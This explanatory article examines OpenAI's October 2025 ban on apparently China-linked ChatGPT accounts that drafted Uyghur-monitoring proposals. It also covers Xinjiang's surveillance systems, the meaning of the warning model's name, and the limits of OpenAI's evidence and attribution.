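# OpenAI's October 2025 ban on China-linked accounts that drafted Uyghur-monitoring proposals

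## What were OpenAI's threat reports and China's surveillance of Uyghurs before October 2025?

On 7 October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to warn police when certain Uyghurs were travelling. Another had asked for plans and promotional material for a tool to scan social media. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in north-west China. Since 2017 the Chinese state has held very large numbers of them in camps. The United States government has called China's treatment of them genocide, a charge Beijing denies.

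### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI announced the ban in one of the threat reports it periodically publishes about users it has banned for malicious use. The series began on 14 February 2024 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), a short post about five hacking groups that the company had investigated with Microsoft. Two of the groups had ties to China and the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They had mostly used the models for routine tasks such as translating papers and finding errors in code. Later reports also covered propaganda, scams and surveillance. By October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the report that contains the Uyghur case.

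OpenAI's investigations team writes the reports. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, spent years tracking online influence operations before he joined the company. The team studies how suspect accounts use OpenAI's models, and also uses the models to help pursue leads. Many of the case studies follow a template that covers who the actor seems to be, how the accounts behaved, what text or code they got out of the model, and what effect it had. OpenAI also uses the reports for advocacy. The October 2025 report opens with a reference to the company's policy submission to the White House and its case for "democratic AI", meaning AI shaped by American democratic principles.

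A ban is a modest sanction. OpenAI disables the account and often shares technical clues with other companies, but the user keeps any text already copied and can try to open a new account or switch to another company's model. The October report has a chapter on a Russian propaganda operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in its first report that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

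### Access from China, and the rule on national security

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* does not list China, and *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI may block or suspend accounts accessed from unlisted countries. People in China therefore typically connect through a VPN (virtual private network), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere so that they appear to be connecting from that server's location.

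So OpenAI might have closed some of these accounts because of their location alone, but the reason it gave was that they "violated our policies on national security uses". It did not quote a specific clause. The page that makes this accusation links to a post by OpenAI (2024) on its approach to national security, but that post describes an internal review of each proposed partnership and contains no general ban on national security work.

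The clause that fits best is in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which forbids using the services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI had posted this wording by 3 October 2025, but it took effect only on 29 October, three weeks after the threat report came out on 7 October. The version in force that day dated from January. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the threat report of that February, summarizes the company's policies at the time as prohibiting "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", including on behalf of governments. The banned users probably broke that rule too, if drafting a proposal for surveillance counts as using AI for surveillance.

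Under the October 2025 clause, an agency may use OpenAI's models for national security work only if OpenAI approves. The same policy has other rules that are more directly relevant to this case, which forbid classifying people by their personal traits and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

In *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November 2026, OpenAI widened the clause to cover "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Adding law enforcement matters in a case like this one because a police force that watches travellers could have said that its work was ordinary law enforcement. The new policy also refers to OpenAI's principles for government partnerships, which rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, including inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage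 them.

### The detentions and the genocide dispute

Xinjiang is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Deadly riots broke out in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and bombers attacked a market there in 2014. The authorities responded with what they called a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". It became far harsher after Chen Quanguo, previously the Communist Party's chief in Tibet, became Xinjiang's party secretary in 2016.

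The authorities then detained people on a mass scale, mostly without criminal charge. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, cites credible estimates that they were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and some suffered torture. The organisation takes an official instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken" as a sign that the aim was to detain as many "untrustworthy" people as possible.

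In January 2021 the US State Department determined that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, and several Western parliaments passed similar motions. The legal dispute over genocide is largely about intent, because the 1948 Genocide Convention requires that the perpetrator mean to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Much of the argument concerns forced sterilisation and other measures to prevent births. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's conduct may amount to crimes against humanity, but it did not call the conduct genocide.

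The Chinese government denies all of it. Officials describe the camps as vocational training centres that taught Mandarin and job skills and drew people away from extremism. In December 2019 they said all the trainees had graduated. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. But Human Rights Watch says Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that they include "abnormal" beards and certain names for babies. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much violence there was, or how much of it had foreign links, because the government controls the information.

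### How the IJOP picks people out

Police in Xinjiang find many of their suspects through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a data system supplied by a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from the phone app that officers use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app's November 2017 version in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central system, so they could see what the app required officers to do but not how the platform analyzed data.

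The platform first collects data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. It also takes in records of electricity use and of visits to petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Officials add more by hand during home visits, down to a person's blood type and height in centimetres. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number.

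The platform then looks for departures from what it treats as normal. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of this worked by simple rules of the form "if a, then b", and the system may have been cruder than officials advertised. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, an officer gets an instruction to find out why. Other triggers include:

- using a phone registered to someone else, or an "unusual" amount of electricity
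- leaving the area of one's *hukou* (household registration) without police permission
- staying abroad "too long"
- a phone, identity card or vehicle going "off-grid", so that the system loses track of it
- being related to someone who has a new phone number or foreign links

The app also has officers check phones for 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. People in China need software such as VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

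Most of these triggers are neutral on religion and ethnicity, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system gathers data on everybody in Xinjiang. But the system as a whole was not neutral. An Urumqi businessman showed Human Rights Watch (2018) a 2017 IJOP form on which he had to state whether he was a Uyghur, how many times a day he prayed and whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

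Once the platform has flagged someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their family, often searches the phone, fills in a feedback form and marks whether the police should investigate further. If an identity card has gone off-grid, the officer can choose the reason from a menu that lists "subjected to political education" alongside "gone to school" and "in hospital". The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so they have little reason to ignore a flag.

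When the system recognises someone at a checkpoint, the app's code provides for three responses: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. Some people find out they are on a list only when an alarm sounds. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre, moved about freely for a week after his release, and then set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. Another interviewee said officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone, asked for proof that it had come with the phone, and took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

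Leaked government documents show how often a flag ended that way. They are part of the China Cables, a set of classified papers that ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, published with partner newspapers in 2019. A bulletin of 25 June 2017 covers about a week in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the breakdown:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged as "suspicious" | 24,412 |
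| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
| Criminally detained | 706 |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Left pending | 5,508 |

ICIJ's own summary also gives 15,683 as the number of people sent to the camps. Criminal detentions and camp detentions together account for 67% of the people the system flagged, or 87% if pending cases are excluded. The Irish Times therefore slightly overstates the result when it comments that the authorities judged almost everyone flagged to deserve detention. Still, officers who followed up a flag in that week usually locked the person up, and they sent 22 people to the camps for every one they criminally detained.

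### Key persons, and Uyghurs who travel

Police all over China keep lists of "key persons" (重点人员), people they single out for special monitoring. The usual categories include drug users, former convicts, people with severe mental illness, petitioners (who take grievances to higher authorities) and anyone suspected of terrorism or of threatening "stability". A person can be listed without a current criminal case. Xinjiang's app has its own version, with 36 "person types" for officers to choose from. It also treats a link to someone under special watch as a reason for suspicion. Its Chinese term for such people, 关注人员, also appears in the Chinese name of the warning model that one of the banned users described to ChatGPT.

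The lists are most useful to the police when people move. The IJOP alerts officers when someone moves into or out of a registered area and gives them a record of the person's trajectory. Officers at the destination then apparently have to visit the migrant and ask when and why he or she came, and where and with whom he or she is staying. Warning of an "inflow" was thus standard practice inside Xinjiang by 2017.

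Evidence of surveillance outside the region is less complete. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2017), described the "Police Cloud", big-data systems designed to track and predict the activities of dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities, including people with what the authorities call "extreme thoughts". In April 2019 The New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used facial recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. CloudWalk, a Chinese vendor, was meanwhile advertising a system that would alert police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

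It is unclear whether these systems share data with Xinjiang's. The IJOP app has a category for Xinjiang residents living elsewhere in China, so Xinjiang officials were collecting information on them. But when the system loses track of a vehicle, the explanations an officer can choose from include that it has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasons that a platform connected to its counterparts in other provinces would already have had that information. Police elsewhere who wanted advance notice of Uyghur arrivals may therefore have been unable to get it from existing systems.

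None of this surveillance needed a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's February 2025 report gave the clearest sign among its earlier reports that surveillance contractors were adopting such models. OpenAI had banned a group of users, probably in China, who were writing sales pitches for a tool to monitor foreign social media for protests and who claimed to supply Chinese security services. One of them was debugging code that most often used Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The same account also referred to Alibaba's Qwen and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm the group's claims or tell whether anyone had used the code. If the tool did run on a downloaded copy of Llama, banning its makers from ChatGPT would not have stopped it from working.

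## What did the banned accounts ask ChatGPT to do?

The China chapter of OpenAI's October report is less than four pages long and gives five examples. Two are plans for surveillance systems, and three are research requests. OpenAI describes them as a selection from the accounts it banned and does not give a total. It paraphrases each request, usually in a sentence or two, and prints none of the conversations.

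OpenAI is more certain of some of these users' government links than of others. The chapter's subtitle calls them "individuals apparently linked to PRC government entities" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China), while a later sentence says only that they are "potentially linked". OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a web copy of the chapter, keeps this wording in the body, but its opening summary calls the accounts "PRC-linked" without qualification.

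### The two proposals

One user asked for promotional materials and project plans for a social media monitoring tool, which the user called a "probe" (探针). It would scan Twitter/X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user considered extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. People in mainland China cannot normally open any of these platforms, so the tool would mostly have monitored people abroad, plus those in China who get around the blocks. Unlike "extremist speech", the other categories do not imply wrongdoing, and they would cover almost any post about religion or politics.

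OpenAI hedges most about this user, who was "possibly using a VPN to access our services from China". The tool was "purportedly" for a government client, which suggests that OpenAI was relying on the user's claim. The user also asked for promotional material, which a company selling to the police is more likely to need than a police officer is. Such companies are common. Dirks and Cook (2019), in *China's Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets*, counted 40 that were building surveillance databases.

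The other proposal was for the warning model, a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records. It would give police early warning when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. OpenAI calls this classification "an otherwise undefined category". It judges the user who asked for help writing the proposal "likely connected to a government entity". This is the firmest wording it uses for any of the five, though "connected" could cover a contractor as well as an official.

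OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT wrote either document or refused, although other chapters of the same report cover this. The chapter on Russian-speaking malware developers has a section headed "Completions", which lists what the users got from the model and notes that it refused clearly malicious requests. The China chapter has no such section. OpenAI writes that "the proposal described a tool", which might mean that a draft existed, but the user could have typed that description into the prompt. OpenAI would have had good reason to mention a refusal, so the model probably helped with at least some of the drafting.

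OpenAI is clearer about what the users did not request. It says the user with the probe did no monitoring through ChatGPT, and the user with the warning model asked "only to develop a general proposal", not for help building anything. Turning a proposal into a running system would still require approval, funding, access to the booking data, software and someone to maintain the list of names. The group in the February case, also the subject of OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), had got further and was already debugging code.

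### The three research requests

OpenAI assessed the remaining examples as a group. It said the users "appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities" and appeared to be trying to use ChatGPT for targeted profiling and online research.

One banned user asked ChatGPT to identify who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government. Another asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI does not name the X account or explain what the petition was about. It reports that in both cases its models returned only publicly available information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' identities. ChatGPT may have withheld those details, or they may not have been public. If they weren't public, a user who asked about a less careful critic might have got a name.

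The last user asked ChatGPT to find and summarize each day's breaking news relevant to China, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the birthday of the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan Buddhist leader. OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT's responses. It compares this kind of use to an internet or social media search.

A foreign correspondent might ask for the same news digest, so the case for a ban over it depends almost entirely on who apparently asked. The proposal for the warning model, though, would be objectionable whoever had asked for it. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated prompts.

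### What the warning model's name means

The full Chinese name is 高危涉维吾尔关注人员流入预警模型. Term by term:

| Chinese | English |
|---|---|
| 高危 | high-risk |
| 涉 | involving, related to |
| 维吾尔 | Uyghur |
| 关注人员 | persons of concern |
| 流入 | inflow |
| 预警 | early warning |
| 模型 | model |

OpenAI's English version of the name, "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", leaves out 关注人员 ("persons of concern"), which is a police term. A fuller translation would be "early-warning model for the inflow of high-risk Uyghur-related persons of concern". Luo, who teaches at Henan Police College, uses a close variant, 重点关注人员 ("key persons of concern"), in *大数据平台在市域治安风险防控中的设计与应用* (2025), which sets out a design for a "big data platform" for city policing. The term suggests that the proposal started from people the police already watch rather than from all Uyghurs, although such a list can be very long.

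The warning model's name includes the prefix 涉, "related to", which Luo uses in 涉毒物品, "drug-related items". The name puts an ethnic group where a type of crime might otherwise go. The prefix also makes the category vaguer than "Uyghur" alone. A Han Chinese woman with a Uyghur husband could count as Uyghur-related, and so perhaps could a trader who often visits Xinjiang.

Luo uses "model" to mean something more like a profile, so the word at the end need not refer to a language model. To build one for habitual thieves, for example, analysts would take five years of theft cases and pick out features such as the area, the thieves' movements and their methods. A deep-learning algorithm (software that learns patterns from examples) would then look for people with similar features and predict where they will be active. The inputs include flight, train and hotel records. OpenAI describes the warning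 model more simply, as a comparison of bookings with police records, but could not confirm what technology the user had in mind.

### How such a system would work

The process starts when someone books a ticket under their real identity, which is usually mandatory in China. The Ministry of Transport's rules on real-name rail tickets, *铁路旅客车票实名制管理办法* (2022), took effect in January 2023. They require rail companies to check the traveller's identity document when selling a ticket, record both the identity and the purchase, and refuse a sale to anyone without valid identification. Staff also check the document against the ticket before boarding. Companies can exempt some suburban, intercity and slow trains. The rules require staff to keep passengers' data confidential, but forbid only illegal sharing. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police had access to all hotel, flight and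 train records.

Next, a computer looks up the traveller's identity number in a police list. Each number belongs to one person, so mistaken identity is unlikely. Chinese police have run such checks for about two decades. In 2006 they launched the Dynamic Control System, a national database with records on more than two million registered drug users. According to Dirks and Cook, it alerts police whenever one of those people uses their identity number in a computerised transaction, such as buying a train ticket. Officers can then intercept the traveller and demand a urine test.

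Finally, the system alerts police at the destination. Police in the eastern Chinese province of Shandong were already receiving such alerts in 2015. Every morning at eight, a system called "Morning at 8" sent messages to officers' phones about people of concern who had entered their area, based on the previous day's records from hotels, internet cafes, airlines and other sources. Human Rights Watch cites a local legal newspaper's account of a case from September 2015, when the system flagged a drug user named Mai who had gone to stay at a hotel. Officers went to check on him, discovered that his sister had been in trouble for "endangering state security", and put him under special monitoring because of it.

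"Morning at 8" told officers about people who had already arrived. The warning model would have used bookings, so police could have been waiting on the platform when people arrived. This idea was not new, because the Dynamic Control System also works this way.

The closest known parallel is a police alert system in Shanghai. Freedom House (2023) summarized documents about it that IPVM, a research outlet covering the surveillance industry, had found. The system has 26 modules, one of which identifies Uyghurs arriving in the city, and it can use rail bookings, flight data and hotel check-ins. Introvigne, in *Alibaba Monitors Trips to and from Xinjiang*, adds that it was made for the police of Songjiang, a district of more than 1.5 million people, as a "case study" that other forces could adopt. By these accounts, the module identifies Uyghurs whether or not they are considered high-risk, which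 would make it broader than the system the ChatGPT user proposed more than two years later.

Police have applied the same design to other groups. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a demonstration version of a police platform for Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. A security researcher found the demonstration unprotected on the web. The platform records the carriage and seat of people arriving by train, and it can warn police when a foreign journalist tagged "trackable" enters the area.

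### How many people would it flag?

That depends mostly on who counts as "Uyghur-related". Suppose 200,000 people arrive in a city each day on real-name tickets, and each alert takes the police two hours. All the numbers here, including those in the table, are invented. Each row adds people to the row above it.

| Who counts as "Uyghur-related" | Alerts per day | Police hours per day |
|---|---|---|
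| Uyghurs with a record of terrorism or state-security offences | 5 | 10 |
| Plus their relatives, and anyone who has travelled with them twice | 60 | 120 |
| Plus all other Uyghurs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Plus everyone else with household registration in Xinjiang | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The bookings and the software are the same in every row, so the number of alerts rises 600-fold only because somebody has widened the list. More accurate matching would not help the people on it, since the software would have identified all 3,000 of them correctly.

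The wider definitions are plausible. Human Rights Watch found that the police system in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, was designed to let officers search for anyone who had travelled twice with a person of concern. Police in Yancheng, Jiangsu province, wanted to map the movements of vehicles registered in Xinjiang. Police in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, listed "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang" as a group their system could monitor.

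The widest definition would keep 750 officers busy for a full eight-hour shift every day, so a police force might narrow it or ignore most of the alerts. The "high-risk" condition could also reduce the number of alerts. If police rated one in ten of the 500 people in the third row as high-risk, the alerts would fall to 50. But if they used criteria as loose as those of the IJOP, which flags a long stay abroad as suspicious, the condition might exclude few people.

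### ChatGPT's part was paperwork

Like the older police systems, the warning model would not need a language model. The hard part is usually getting usable data. Luo complains that in one Chinese city only 2.8% of about 10.9 billion administrative records were available for combined use. Human Rights Watch likewise cites Chinese academics who found that other agencies resisted giving data to the police and that records from different programmes were hard to reconcile. A proposal drafted by ChatGPT could not have fixed these problems, but it could have saved the user time and perhaps made the idea more persuasive to whoever controlled the budget.

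The probe is a somewhat different case, because language models are good at classifying posts as extremist or political. But OpenAI does not report what the probe was supposed to run on, and the user asked ChatGPT only for plans and publicity. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo also played down the novelty in Lyngaas and Sciutto's *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, a CNN story, suggesting that Chinese officials had heard of AI and hoped it would make their existing surveillance "a little bit better".

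OpenAI's executive summary says the uses in all five examples "appear to have been individual rather than institutional", and the chapter describes the activity as "consistent with" individual use rather than large-scale adoption. This describes how people used ChatGPT but doesn't establish whom they were working for. An official who drafts a police proposal on a personal account is an individual user, even if the proposal then goes to the whole department.

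OpenAI also calls its findings a "limited snapshot" of how people in this setting use different AI models. It can see only what happens on its own service. A Chinese police force adopting a language model across the organisation would probably choose a Chinese one, and OpenAI would have no record of how it was used.

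## How far can OpenAI's account be checked?

OpenAI is well placed to know whether people typed these requests into ChatGPT. It hedges about whether those people were tied to the Chinese government, and it says it cannot confirm whether the government has used either surveillance system. No outsider appears to have confirmed the requests, the government ties or the existence of the systems, though there is much better reason to believe that the requests were made than that the systems were finished.

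### Did anyone make these requests?

OpenAI has almost certainly seen the conversations, since they took place on its own service. It can also follow an account over time and compare it with others. In February 2025, according to Axios, the company said it could link certain tweets to web articles in a different campaign only because it had seen how the people behind them used AI. Nobody else has this access to ChatGPT activity, so OpenAI's reports contain information that outsiders could not otherwise learn and usually cannot check.

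For the two proposals, OpenAI published only an English paraphrase and two Chinese phrases, the word for "probe" and the full name of the warning model. The model's name is the best evidence an outsider can examine. It contains police jargon, so whoever coined it probably knew how Chinese police write.

There are also more general reasons to trust OpenAI on this point. Six named employees signed its announcement of the report, and outsiders can check parts of the report's other chapters. In the chapter on phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal information or get into computers), OpenAI's findings overlapped with what the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had published about the same hackers. In at least one instance, the hackers reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address they used to register a ChatGPT account. The chapter on Russian propaganda includes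 screenshots and follower counts.

The China chapter has nothing like this, partly because propaganda has to appear in public to work, while a police proposal can stay on somebody's laptop.

The main worry is that OpenAI's summary could mislead by leaving things out, rather than by inventing them. For example, OpenAI writes that "Uyghur-related and high-risk" was an otherwise undefined category. The user may never have defined it, or the definition may have been in a document that OpenAI never saw. News coverage doesn't help much. The CNN story by Lyngaas and Sciutto is not a second source, because its account of the requests relies on the report and on comments from OpenAI's Ben Nimmo.

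### Were the users tied to the Chinese government?

OpenAI did not explain why it judged the user behind the warning model "likely connected to a government entity", or why it had vaguer suspicions about the user with the probe.

OpenAI sometimes has good evidence about who its users are. For other accounts, it has cited working hours, the language of the prompts, registration details and things users wrote about themselves. It can also be cautious. The October report describes Korean-speaking hackers whose apparent time zones and choice of topics were consistent with North Korea, and whose activity overlapped with a campaign the security company Trellix had already described, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity. "Likely connected" therefore probably rests on more than a prompt typed in Chinese during Beijing office hours, but this is a guess because OpenAI has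 not shown its evidence.

Even if the judgement is right, "connected" could mean several things. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of banned users as probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. The October chapter is less specific. The user who drafted the Uyghur proposal might have been a police officer, a contractor's salesman or a lecturer at a police college. It seems less likely that the user was only pretending to work for the police, because someone who wants a document drafted gains little by lying to ChatGPT about whom it is for.

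In the conclusion of the same June 2026 report, OpenAI writes that "Chinese government entities have also asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal" for tracking the travel of Uyghur-related people. The October report described only one user and qualified the claim with "likely". OpenAI links to that report but offers no new evidence for the change, so the earlier wording is more reliable.

Companies can have good reasons to keep the grounds for an attribution secret, since people who know how they were caught can avoid it next time. Reddit, which was investigating Russian propaganda on its site, said in 2018 that it did not want to "tip our hand too much" (quoted in François and douek, 2021, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). But companies can explain their methods without revealing every detail. Facebook declined to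 make a "definitive attribution" of such propaganda in April 2017, and by July 2018 its security chief had published an outline of how the company attributes campaigns.

### Do the systems exist, and has anyone used them?

OpenAI knows least about the tools and whether the Chinese government used them. It says it cannot independently verify whether any part of the government has used the probe. For the warning model, it says it cannot verify the intended technology or any government use.

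OpenAI never says whether anyone had built either system. The request for promotional material is only weak evidence that a working probe already existed, because companies often advertise unfinished software. The warning model was probably at an earlier stage, because people usually write proposals to get approval for things they do not have yet.

A matching document from the Chinese side would settle much of this. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public procurement notice, leaked file or independent investigation that matches the warning model, even though its long Chinese name ought to be easy to search for. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* gives the kind of detail that is missing. It identifies both the police involved, in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou, and the people they track, "Uyghur university students". The project automatically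 alerts police to "abnormal behaviors", including certain types of purchases.

The lack of a notice is only weak evidence that nobody built the system. A rejected proposal would leave no notice, but police could also have built the system themselves or changed its name. Existing police systems, such as the one in Shanghai, make the proposal plausible but don't show that it went any further. A police force that already had such a system would have had less reason to propose one.

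### What OpenAI left out

Anyone trying to check the case would want at least the following, which OpenAI did not publish:

- the number of accounts it banned
- the dates of the requests (the announcement says only that the case studies come "from the past quarter", so probably July to September 2025)
- the prompts, even as translated excerpts
- ChatGPT's answers to the two users with surveillance proposals
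- the agency or province involved
- the grounds for linking any of the users to the government

Some of the missing details would be awkward to publish, since naming an agency, for example, might identify the user. But OpenAI could have given the number of accounts and the month of each request while revealing very little about who made them. The province would have been especially useful, because inflow alerts were already routine inside Xinjiang by 2017 and are less well documented elsewhere.

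In the China chapter, OpenAI also does not mention sharing anything with other companies, though it says in the hacking chapters that it shared technical clues with industry partners, who then have some chance of noticing if OpenAI is wrong.

### Three other cases from OpenAI

The February 2025 case, Operation "Peer Review", is the closest match to the October 2025 case. OpenAI reported that the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and kept mainland business hours, which gives some grounds for thinking they were in China. It also published the name of their tool, the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also had it read and translate screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights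 protests in Western cities.

The claims about embassies and agents resemble sales material, so they may be exaggerated. The code is better evidence, because somebody was evidently trying to make the tool work, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used it. Metz (2025) was less careful, writing in the New York Times article *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* that OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool.

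That tool was supposed to cover X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. The probe's list is the same except that it has TikTok instead of Telegram. OpenAI does not connect the two, and the overlap is weak evidence that they came from the same company, because almost any tool for monitoring foreign social media would start with these platforms. The case makes it more believable that people selling surveillance tools in China use ChatGPT for their pitches, but it has little bearing on whether anyone planned to compare train bookings with a list of Uyghurs.

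The February 2026 case is by far the best supported. OpenAI banned one account, which it linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert propaganda and harassment aimed at critics of the Chinese Communist Party and at foreign politicians. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

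The status report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October onwards, alongside memes that fitted the plan. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. Such small audiences make the match convincing, because someone with no connection to the campaign would probably not have known about the hashtag.

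Other matches are weaker evidence. The user described a campaign to spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary in August 2023. But Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the hoax that October, so the user could have read about it. The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already exposed that site in May 2024.

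Much of the rest is unconfirmed, including the user's claims that 300 people in one province worked on these operations and that operatives had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI writes that "we cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims". CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that there is evidence of only one account. Nimmo nevertheless told reporters that the effort was "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. His view of the scale relied heavily on one person's status reports, and people reporting on their own unit's work have an incentive to make it look busy. However, US prosecutors had accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of using similar tactics.

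Outsiders can look for the posts, but they have to take OpenAI's word that the user mentioned the hashtag. If they accept that, the case makes the October account more plausible, because it involves someone tied to Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT for office paperwork. That person did so even though, according to the status reports, colleagues had Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The case also gives outsiders reason not to assume that OpenAI's intervention stopped a plan. But it concerns propaganda and harassment, so it cannot confirm a proposal to track travellers.

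In the June 2026 case, the users wanted a concept for an AI system that would monitor "key persons" on social media, automatically collect "harmful" information from them, download videos for analysis and send risk notifications. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for how to collect it. OpenAI disclosed far less about ChatGPT's answer on the warning model. The October user might have received an equally general answer, but the two requests came months apart, perhaps to different versions of ChatGPT, and a proposal needs less technical detail than a design.

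OpenAI also explained its attribution in June. The users wrote in simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and repeatedly used terms typical of China's public security system, for example when asking about crowd movements in Shanghai and people petitioning the authorities. But OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". The name of the warning model in the October case is also police jargon. If OpenAI relied mainly on vocabulary in October, "likely connected to a government entity" was a bolder conclusion than the one it drew from similar evidence in June.

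### Threat reports as evidence

These cases can't be used to estimate how common such requests are. Before a case appears in a threat report, a user has to choose ChatGPT over other models, and OpenAI has to notice, decide that the user broke its rules and pick the case for publication. The October report gives no figures for any of these steps in its China chapter, so its five examples could have come from a handful of bans or from thousands. If OpenAI publishes more such cases next year, it could simply have hired more investigators.

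Researchers have found similar problems with reports by cybersecurity companies. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), which studied public reporting by these companies and by independent research centres, found that the companies neglect attacks on civil society groups, which often cannot pay for high-end protection. It concluded that the companies' reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence". That bias may not apply to OpenAI, which was not selling protection to Uyghurs, but OpenAI also chooses what to publish and has its own commercial and political interests.

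François and douek, who studied the reports social media companies publish about propaganda campaigns, argue that vague and inconsistent rules create perverse incentives for the companies and distort what the public learns. But they credit some companies with sharing the underlying data with outsiders. In 2018 Tumblr published a list of usernames linked to state propaganda, and Twitter followed with a more detailed archive. Facebook released much less in April 2018, but still included three PDFs and two images with sample posts and adverts.

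There seems to be little research on AI companies' threat reports specifically. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, defends them on the grounds that one company's account of an attack helps others prepare. This is a good argument for publishing details of phishing, but a weaker one for the Uyghur case, which contains almost nothing that another company could act on.

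*Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, an article in The Strategist, points out that Twitter also used to work with outside researchers, which allowed independent scrutiny. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which owns The Strategist, was one of the groups Twitter worked with. OpenAI could not do exactly the same, because most tweets are public and ChatGPT conversations are not. But it could let a few outside researchers read the banned accounts' conversations in confidence and say whether they agree with its account.

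## How did governments, Uyghur groups and the press react?

Most of the public reaction to the Uyghur case came from journalists. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed OpenAI's findings in general terms, and Uyghur groups shared them, apparently without adding evidence of their own.

### The Chinese government

When CNN asked the Chinese embassy about the findings, spokesman Liu Pengyu replied, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China" (Lyngaas and Sciutto, 7 October 2025). He said China's approach to regulating AI balanced development with security, and he mentioned ethical guidelines and laws on algorithms, generative AI and data security.

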